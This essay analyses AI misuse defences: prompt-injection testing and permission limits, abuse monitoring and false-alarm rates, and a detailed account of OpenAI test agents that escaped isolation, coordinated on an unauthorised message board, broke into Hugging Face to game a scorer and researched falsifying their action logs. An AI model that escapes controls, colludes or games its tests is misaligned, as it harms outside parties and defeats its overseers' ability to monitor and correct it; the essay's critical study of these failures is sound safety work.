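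Prompt injection resembles an older database problem called SQL injection, in which text that a stranger typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers solved SQL injection by setting the structure of the command before inserting the stranger's text. Ordinary language has no such structure to set, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely cured.

Many defences try to detect hostile text or train the model to ignore it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why early results for these defences were misleading. Researchers had tested twelve of them, mostly against fixed lists of attacks, and reported that few or no attacks succeeded. When other researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time.

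Repeated attempts also help an attacker, and software can easily make a hundred of them. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, about 99 percent of attacks would have succeeded within a hundred attempts, so the model evidently resisted some attacks consistently.

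Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a more general test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. However, zero successes in 129 scenarios would not be surprising even if the true rate were 2 percent. A company whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day still has to plan for some attacks to succeed.

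A system can protect against hostile text by limiting what the agent is allowed to do. David C passes on the rule that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. Suppose an assistant can read, send and delete a manager's email. When it opens a message from a stranger, the software around the model removes its permission to send and delete. If the message tells the assistant to forward the manager's files, the model may be fooled and try to obey, but the software blocks the action because the stranger could not have forwarded them either. The protection works because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack. By contrast, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a defence inside the prompt or model can't control what the agent does once hostile text has influenced it.

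Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack they designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. They used a small model and only one kind of tailored attack, so they describe the result as a single data point.

Permission limits can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL, a stricter system, completed 77 percent of its test tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Such systems are better at stopping forbidden actions than information leaks. They can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, and if a user pastes in a stranger's text, they may treat it as having the user's own authority.

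*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires and removing them when the task ends. An attack described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows why this matters. A criminal planted instructions in the automated testing system of a company that sells AI services and obtained the system's credentials, including live keys to several developers' models. Better detection might have caught the instructions, but the criminal could not have obtained live keys from a testing system that didn't have any.

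People have to choose these limits before software can enforce them. An agent with fewer permissions is usually less useful and takes more work to set up, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to grant too many.

### Finding abuse across accounts

Filters and permission limits act on one exchange or action at a time, while monitoring can connect the activity of many accounts over several months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigations that begin when detection software, staff or outside partners flag something suspicious. Investigators read the activity to find out what the person was doing and, where possible, who is responsible. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards.

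*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself. The safeguards failed to stop Claude from helping, and monitoring detected the group only after the attacks had begun.

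Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 covers abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Another group, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about fifty, and two of its members were undergraduates. In one set of cases Anthropic helped victims to limit the damage, and where appropriate it shared what it knew with the authorities and other companies. Sharing this information may be as valuable as banning the users, because a ban protects only the developer that imposes it.

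Anthropic stopped every operation in the report, but it could only include those it had found, so the report can't be used to estimate how much abuse the company misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the only case involving the company's Fable or Mythos models was one of distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another on its output. That fits Anthropic's claim that Fable's filters are strong. But Fable was publicly available for only a small part of the period, and criminals who used it successfully may have escaped notice.

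Bans can also come too late. In one breach, criminals used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If a monitor flags such an attack but a reviewer doesn't read the flag until the next morning, the company may learn who attacked it but can't undo the theft of its secrets.

### Ninety-five real cases among ten thousand flags

Reviewers are slow partly because malicious conversations are so rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Reviewers then receive 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A 0.1 percent false-alarm rate isn't pessimistic, since even Anthropic's January filter flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

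At five minutes each, the flags would take about 840 hours to read. The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognise 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirm only 1 percent of the false alarms, the company will ban about 86 malicious users and 100 innocent ones, assuming one conversation per user, so more than half of its bans would be wrong.

The 100 innocent people need a way to appeal. The reviewer needs new evidence, because rereading the same conversation may well lead to the same mistake. A security tester, for example, could provide their contract with the company whose systems they were testing. Attackers will appeal too, and some will send forged contracts, so the reviewer also has to verify the evidence.

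According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for breaches that can include using Claude from an unsupported country. An error rate of only 1 percent would mean that 14,500 accounts were banned by mistake.

Reviewers can do much better by looking at whole accounts. Suppose the 100 malicious conversations come from five accounts with 20 each, and the harmless ones from a million accounts with ten each. By chance, about 45 innocent accounts would receive two or more false alarms, and probably none would receive three. Each malicious account would receive about 19 flags. Reviewers who started with the most frequently flagged accounts would find all five attackers almost immediately.

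In practice, false alarms fall repeatedly on the same innocent people, such as professional testers, whose daily work resembles an attack. Attackers can also divide their work among many accounts, so investigators have to look for links between accounts, such as shared tools or targets. Comparing accounts can reveal trends that no single conversation would show. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic compared the attackers' techniques with a standard catalogue and found that they were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

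Identity checks could help by letting known professionals do work that the filters would otherwise block and by keeping banned people from coming back. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for defenders who use its Opus models, and it first offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations. But checking someone's identity at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account later. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to a model, and a stolen key makes an attack look like the customer's own activity. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Another group defeated the identity checks of financial exchanges and online marketplaces and kept the verified accounts for later use.

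A developer must therefore keep checking whether an account's behaviour still fits its owner. If a retailer's key suddenly starts being used to probe government networks, the developer should cancel the key and call the retailer rather than ban it, because a ban would punish the victim of a stolen key. Stricter checks also reduce honest users' privacy, as with age verification for ChatGPT, and criminals may try to steal the identity documents that users submit.

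### Whether defences belong with the developer or downstream

These false alarms fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. One of their examples is an ordinary email that links to a fraudulent page. Another is biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about general laboratory work, so a model could be sure of refusing only if it refused all bioengineering requests. Anthropic did something close to that with Fable 5 two years later. Anthropic also writes that context separates legitimate from harmful work in cybersecurity: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

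They conclude that most defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They first treated non-consensual sexual images as an exception, but no longer do, because a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured has consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is often worthwhile, because it restricts users far less than refusing to write any emails.

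The argument is weaker because a developer can obtain more context than a model has in a single conversation, for example by verifying professionals' identities and reviewing an account's recent activity. Filters can also improve. After the August update to Fable 5, its filter separated more of the harmless biology from the dangerous biology than it had at launch, although the update did little for professional researchers.

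Developers can also see patterns that no downstream defender can. Anthropic could see the Russian group planning and running its whole campaign, while each of the 20 or more organisations the group targeted could see only the attack on itself. The group's software also checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until they no longer detected it. Downstream defences that recognise known malware will struggle against an attacker who can rewrite it this quickly.

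Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They call monitoring "a far easier technical problem" than building safety into a model. In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked. Anthropic's case reports are an improvement, but they don't include an estimate of what monitoring misses.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about filters, and whether to use them depends on the subject. Filters make sense for the most dangerous weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and comparatively few people have a good reason to ask. They are much less suited to persuasive emails, which scanners can stop later. In cybersecurity, filters either block much legitimate work or let many attackers through, so preventing misuse depends more on monitoring and verified access. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* likewise rejects any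 blanket rule about where to intervene.

### What open-weight models change

These defences assume that the developer runs the model. If the developer releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer then can't ban users or see what they ask, and users can remove any filter that came with the model. The security blog Educated Guesswork argues that sophisticated users can turn to such models, so policy has to deal with the downstream effects of misuse.

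A filter on a closed model therefore protects people only from what the available open models can't yet do. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. As open models improve, they catch up on any particular task, so the filter only delays misuse. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses first, which is a good reason to give them early access to a model like Mythos 5.

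Attackers' behaviour suggests that closed models still offer them something that free, downloadable models don't. They go to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude, and the criminal who took keys from the testing system tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Some of the attraction may be convenience, since stolen access is free and requires no hardware.

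Many people who use open models rent access from a hosting company. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring every host, whether its models are open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover criminals who can't afford their own hardware, but not a state agency with its own data centre. Organisations have to rely on their own security against such an agency, such as fixing software flaws quickly and tightly limiting what each account and AI agent can do. In their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they make resilience of this kind their general approach to catastrophic risks.

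## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and monitoring customers' accounts would not have helped because no customer was involved. The harmful behaviour began with the models, although OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it.

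The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models could do if misused, so it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

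### Eight weeks of warnings

The trouble started in training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on an internal service asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had set these agents up to work alone, but others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but training continued with the board still in place.

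On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and also found the message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The agents' activity grew until it crashed the service late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders found that agents had gained administrator powers over the service. They took it offline, closed the route the agents had used and brought up a clean copy, which also happened to wipe the message board. This was a reasonable repair to a security fault, but the leaders of the response did not know about the board or appreciate the significance of agents on separate tasks cooperating. The tests resumed on 7 July.

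Within about a day, agents had internet access and a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert led staff to agents breaking into OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July they made the connection with the Hugging Face intrusion. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week.

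The best evidence of the attack's scale comes from three outside researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began took part.

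### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI instead describes the attack mainly as cheating, with agents looking online for the answers to their tasks.

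OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so they gained nothing from the attack.

They also recognised that they were out of bounds. In reasoning that OpenAI has published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it might help with the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. A few refused to take part, including one that wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical".

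This is misalignment by a standard OpenAI set in advance, which answers Großmann's worry that, after the fact, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI clearly instructed each agent to use only the intended weakness.

### What the training and the test contributed

After the incident, OpenAI searched the research model's training records for earlier signs of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and submitted the copy. The training system scored this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

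OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for such flaws more often as one of the model's training runs went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. The company thinks agents picked up this habit from exercises that let them cooperate through an official tool. These increases are fairly good evidence that training strengthened both tendencies, although nobody has trained the same model without the rewarded cheating for comparison.

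The research model was also in training while the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. If somebody had acted on the May warning, OpenAI might have had a better-behaved model as well as a more secure network. The model's later misbehaviour was a technical cause of the attack, but an earlier management failure may have contributed to that misbehaviour.

The test itself made the problem worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the 198 may have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness.

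Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason, and OpenAI had given some of them far more reasoning time than its products allow. The effects of time and difficulty are hard to separate, because an agent with a hopeless task keeps working and has longer to find the board. OpenAI chose both the reasoning time and the tasks. It could not reasonably have dropped every unsolved task, because a test of new abilities needs tasks that older models fail, but it could have given agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

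### Who knew, and who could stop the tests

OpenAI already had software that scanned agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. It covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents but was not running on these tests. OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters, because they would have stopped the agents from showing what they could do. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can be done without interfering with the test.

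Cost is generally a better excuse for not monitoring agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) explain in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that recording every step an agent takes is expensive and that security analysts already receive more alerts than they can handle. They recommend concentrating on the riskiest uses. By that rule, OpenAI should have made an unreleased model taking a hacking test with its filters off among its first priorities for monitoring.

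Different people still noticed different parts of what was happening. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes how the same activity could look like strange model behaviour to a researcher, register as suspicious traffic in a security system, and look like an unreliable service to its maintenance staff. To Hugging Face it was an intrusion. The remedy depended on the interpretation, and on 5 July the remedy was to repair the service. By then one team had known about the message board for more than a month and the on-call staff had known for eight days, but that knowledge did not reach the leaders of the response in a form they could use.

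It is also unclear who had the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's technical report says that the on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that stopping was not required, but it does not say who would have decided if they had advised stopping. Their advice may have seemed sensible at the time, since some hacking is normal in a hacking test. Restarting on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had seen that agents could take over a service outside their test. Singh compares the restart to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

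OpenAI has been inconsistent about how far it was at fault. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could have". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to the weaker wording. "Should" is the fairer word, because the June alert worked and staff correctly identified its source.

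### What OpenAI's own experiments suggest

OpenAI has reported that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also designed a test after the incident and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler set-up used for research models.

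Both findings come from the company whose conduct is in question and suggest that its current safeguards are good. Wijk and colleagues could not check these findings because their investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were.

The claim about monitoring is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But while investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it has an advantage the July version would have lacked. An extra day also helps only if somebody acts on the warning, and OpenAI had two weeks to act after the alert of 27 June.

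The 100-fold figure needs more caution. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" fall that far, which may not be typical. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, and it may not have been the research model, which it stopped using entirely on 25 July. A 100-fold fall in the tendency also wouldn't necessarily reduce harm 100-fold. A single agent made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face, and hundreds of others then built on it. Seven agents, a hundredth of the 700, would probably have achieved much less, but they might still have achieved something.

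OpenAI obtained this effect without retraining the model, so even a much smaller one would matter. The effect suggests that changing the setting could have prevented much of the harm. The agents that refused to join are evidence that better behaviour by the model could have prevented it too.

### Rogue agents or a failed institution

News coverage often described the agents as "going rogue". Singh objects that this treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. He argues that a company that lets agents choose how to pursue a goal remains responsible for keeping them within limits, even if it could not have predicted exactly what they would do.

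The phrase is also misleading because a rogue employee ignores their training, while these agents seem to have behaved in much the way their training had rewarded. For about a decade, OpenAI had studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way nobody intended. It could have foreseen that agents would try to cheat on a test, even if few people would have predicted that 700 of them would cooperate to do it.

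But Singh's account is better at explaining why nobody stopped the agents than why they attacked. Companies have supervised ordinary software badly for decades, and that software did not divide up the work of breaking into another business. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the METR and Redwood investigators, puts more weight on the agents and calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers say that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

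Other companies' experience supports them. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents that summer, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI's poor communication were the whole explanation, the same behaviour would be less likely elsewhere. But the comparison can't isolate a single cause, because these companies train their models in similar ways and are all in a hurry.

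Relying on either account alone would lead OpenAI to an incomplete remedy. Better communication between teams would not make the research model safe to hand to a customer with weaker monitoring. A model that had learned not to cheat on tests might still surprise its developer in some other way, and someone would have to notice and be able to stop it. The choice of account makes less difference to responsibility. OpenAI trained the model, designed the test and decided to restart it, so unlike the maker of the Kenwood gun detector, it can't blame a separate deployer.

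Legal responsibility is less certain. Cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that American hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

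### Why human approval is weak oversight

Companies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", usually meaning that someone approves an agent's important actions or can pause it. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that this gives people responsibility without the means to exercise it. They list four components of effective oversight. Intervention is the last of them, and it depends on the other three:

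- Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation means being able to see and interpret what it is doing, including the intermediate steps.
- Control means being able to limit its tools, its data and the actions it may take.
- Intervention means stepping in to pause, correct or shut down the agent in time.

A pause button provides the last of these and perhaps some of the third, but it is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

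Their examples show how hard observation can be. In one experiment, researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, but by luck the result fell within the accepted range, so a scientist who approved it without examining the method would have accepted a bad analysis.

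Passi and Singh's framework fits the events at OpenAI well, although they studied scientists using agents rather than a company testing thousands of them, and did not measure how much harm better oversight prevents. On 27 June the on-call staff had observation, because they had seen the message board, but apparently lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger. On 5 July the leaders of the response could take a whole service offline, but they had not learned of the board. An approval button would not have solved either problem.

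Their report also casts doubt on chain of thought, which OpenAI's new monitoring relies on, because models' explanations of their own behaviour can be incomplete or wrong. This criticism is strongest for explanations that a model writes after the event. The Hugging Face agents reasoned in text while they worked, and were remarkably frank. They researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 7 percent of those that Wijk and colleagues studied did so in small trials, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI can make good use of this candour, but it would be risky to assume that future models will be equally frank.

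### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff can now interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment without first proving that something is dangerous.

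The rule is a clear improvement, but its effect depends on what counts as severe. Staff who regarded the June activity as normal for a hacking test might have rated it lower, and then the rule would not have applied. Frequent false alarms would also tempt staff to dismiss alerts quickly.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could come an hour after detection. Agents can do a lot in an hour; 53 of them posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the second message board. But the breach of Hugging Face came more than two days after that board started, so a pause within an hour would have been quick enough in July. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

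The rule covers stopping, but OpenAI's most damaging decision was arguably to restart. The company says it is clarifying who can approve a restart, but it hasn't named a team. Singh would give that power to a safety team that has seen both the researchers' and the security staff's findings. The team could refuse permission even after engineers had repaired the fault, and the company would have to record its reasons for going ahead. This arrangement would have addressed the failure of 7 July more directly than a faster alarm, as long as senior managers did not overrule the team whenever a deadline approached.

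### Investigators and embedded assessors

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on the agents. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later. The first warnings, in May, were therefore out of scope, as were OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The team also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

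OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their judgements in drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent.

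That criticism is fair about the terms but too dismissive of the findings. The investigators published the number of attackers, which OpenAI's report had left out, and their account of the agents' motives differs from the company's. The investigation has a more practical weakness. There were about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words long, so the investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

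Longer access would help with this. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models could not have caught the incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company.

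Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own controls. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly. That right is valuable because readers can then tell whether an assessor found no problem or had no opportunity to look. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither assignment, as described, covers who decides to restart a test.

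Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI does not mention Altman's stronger pledge and presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments AI companies made in September 2026.

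According to Singh, OpenAI has backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, that would make independent verification mandatory. He argues that evaluators need enough time to verify evidence and a remit that includes the company's own decisions. At OpenAI, examining those decisions would mean asking who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew about the message board.

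## What incident databases show about the causes of AI harm

A handful of well-documented cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can't show what usually goes wrong when AI causes harm. To find out, researchers have counted causes in incident databases, which collect public reports of AI failures. One of the largest counts is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026. It covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 were gathered automatically by a monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Another 141 came from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, where people submit incidents and editors review them.

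For each incident, the researchers chose one primary cause, the one they judged closest to the harm.

| Group of causes | Incidents | Share | Largest categories in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisational failures | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398), governance failures or broken rules (227), design that encourages over-reliance or seems misleadingly human (146) |
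| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model failures | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128), hallucination (47) |
| Privacy failures | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

The researchers conclude that AI harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical". If the totals support that, they are the best evidence so far that social factors usually matter more than model defects.

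### The category that decides the result

Violation of contextual norms is the most common cause, accounting for 30 percent of all incidents. In these cases, somebody put a system into a setting where it broke people's expectations about safety, supervision, consent or what suits a child's age. The researchers' example is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023. It discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They call this a deployment failure because the same replies could be fine for an adult. But if the app did tell the model the user's age, a better model would have changed the subject.

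The earlier *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) has a category with nearly the same name, "failure to comply with contextual norms", but counts it as a technical problem of development and evaluation. Its category is narrower, covering things like a chatbot that produces gibberish. Still, a reader who compared only the headline totals would not know that this kind of failure could be classed as either technical or non-technical.

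*Safe by Benchmark* defines its model group narrowly, as systems that work badly because they are unreliable, make things up or learned from poor data. A chatbot that works as its developer trained it to, but flatters a lonely teenager, would probably count as over-reliance or misleading design, which belong to the deployment group. That group includes the death of a fourteen-year-old who had talked to a Character.AI persona for months. Yet flattery can come from training, as it did in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

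### One incident, three causes

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudification app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which spread through messaging groups. The researchers coded this as malicious use, which is easy to defend because the students chose to make the images.

Another coder could call the incident a model failure, because the software produced nude images of recognisable children and a safer image model would have refused. A third could call it a governance failure, because a company offered the app without requiring proof that the person in the photo had consented, and the EU's ban on such apps was three years away. Even the word "misuse" is doubtful here, because nudification apps are made to undress people in photographs.

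For this case, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* recommends checking the consent of the person depicted before the software makes an image, rather than a remedy aimed at the students. That is sensible, but it means that the recorded cause shows who acted last, and a policymaker can learn little from it about what would have prevented the harm.

The same difficulty probably affects many other entries. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, and the researchers attributed 138 of these to contextual norms, 100 to malicious use and 78 to governance. The incidents no doubt differed, but a coder with slightly different habits could have assigned many of them to a different cause.

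The next table shows how far the totals could shift if coders moved whole categories.

| Group of causes | As published | Contextual norms moved to model failures | Contextual norms and malicious use moved to model failures | Malicious use moved to governance failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisational | 779 | 381 | 381 | 1,007 |
| Misuse | 297 | 297 | 69 | 69 |
| Model | 196 | 594 | 822 | 196 |
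| Privacy | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

Not all of these incidents should be reclassified, since many surely belong where they are. But the share attributed to model failures ranges from 15 to 62 percent depending on how the same incidents are classified. Moving 292 of the 398 contextual-norm cases would be enough to make model failures the largest group. If all 398 moved, deployment and misuse would still account for 51 percent of incidents, which is just enough to support "mostly" but not "overwhelmingly".

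The data provide even less support for the claim about benchmarks in the title. The researchers did not record the models' scores on safety tests, so the totals can't show that models which pass such tests go on to cause harm. There are good arguments, independent of these totals, that they do.

### How often the coders agreed

Two coders independently classified a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement on causes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This means they disagreed about a third as often as expected by chance. If the sample had the same mix of causes as the full set, two people assigning causes at random in those proportions would disagree on about 82 percent of incidents, so the coders disagreed on roughly 27 percent, or about 40 of the 150.

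By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones, so this result barely supports tentative conclusions. The researchers acknowledge this and call their findings about causes provisional, but the word "overwhelmingly" does not reflect that caution.

The coders had most trouble telling contextual norms from governance failures, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair lies within a single group, so these disagreements don't affect the four totals. However, alpha measures only whether two people apply the same rulebook in the same way. If the rule is to class an age-inappropriate reply as a deployment failure, both coders will do so, and alpha will rise whether or not the rule is a good one.

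Experts disagree about the cause of an AI incident even when it was invented to illustrate a single cause and is much less messy than a real news report. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios for a survey described below and showed each to four specialists in responsible AI. For three of the scenarios, at least two of the four rejected the intended cause. In another scenario, players of a text-based game share ways to make it write sexual stories about children. It was meant to illustrate a use the developer failed to anticipate, but the experts also found it plausible as a failure of safety guardrails and as malicious use.

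### What a news report can show

Incident databases depend heavily on journalists, lawsuits and regulators. *Safe by Benchmark* warns that this favours sudden, shocking or legally visible events over harms that build up in private, such as dependence on a chatbot. The paper itself relies mostly on English-language sources and includes no child's own account.

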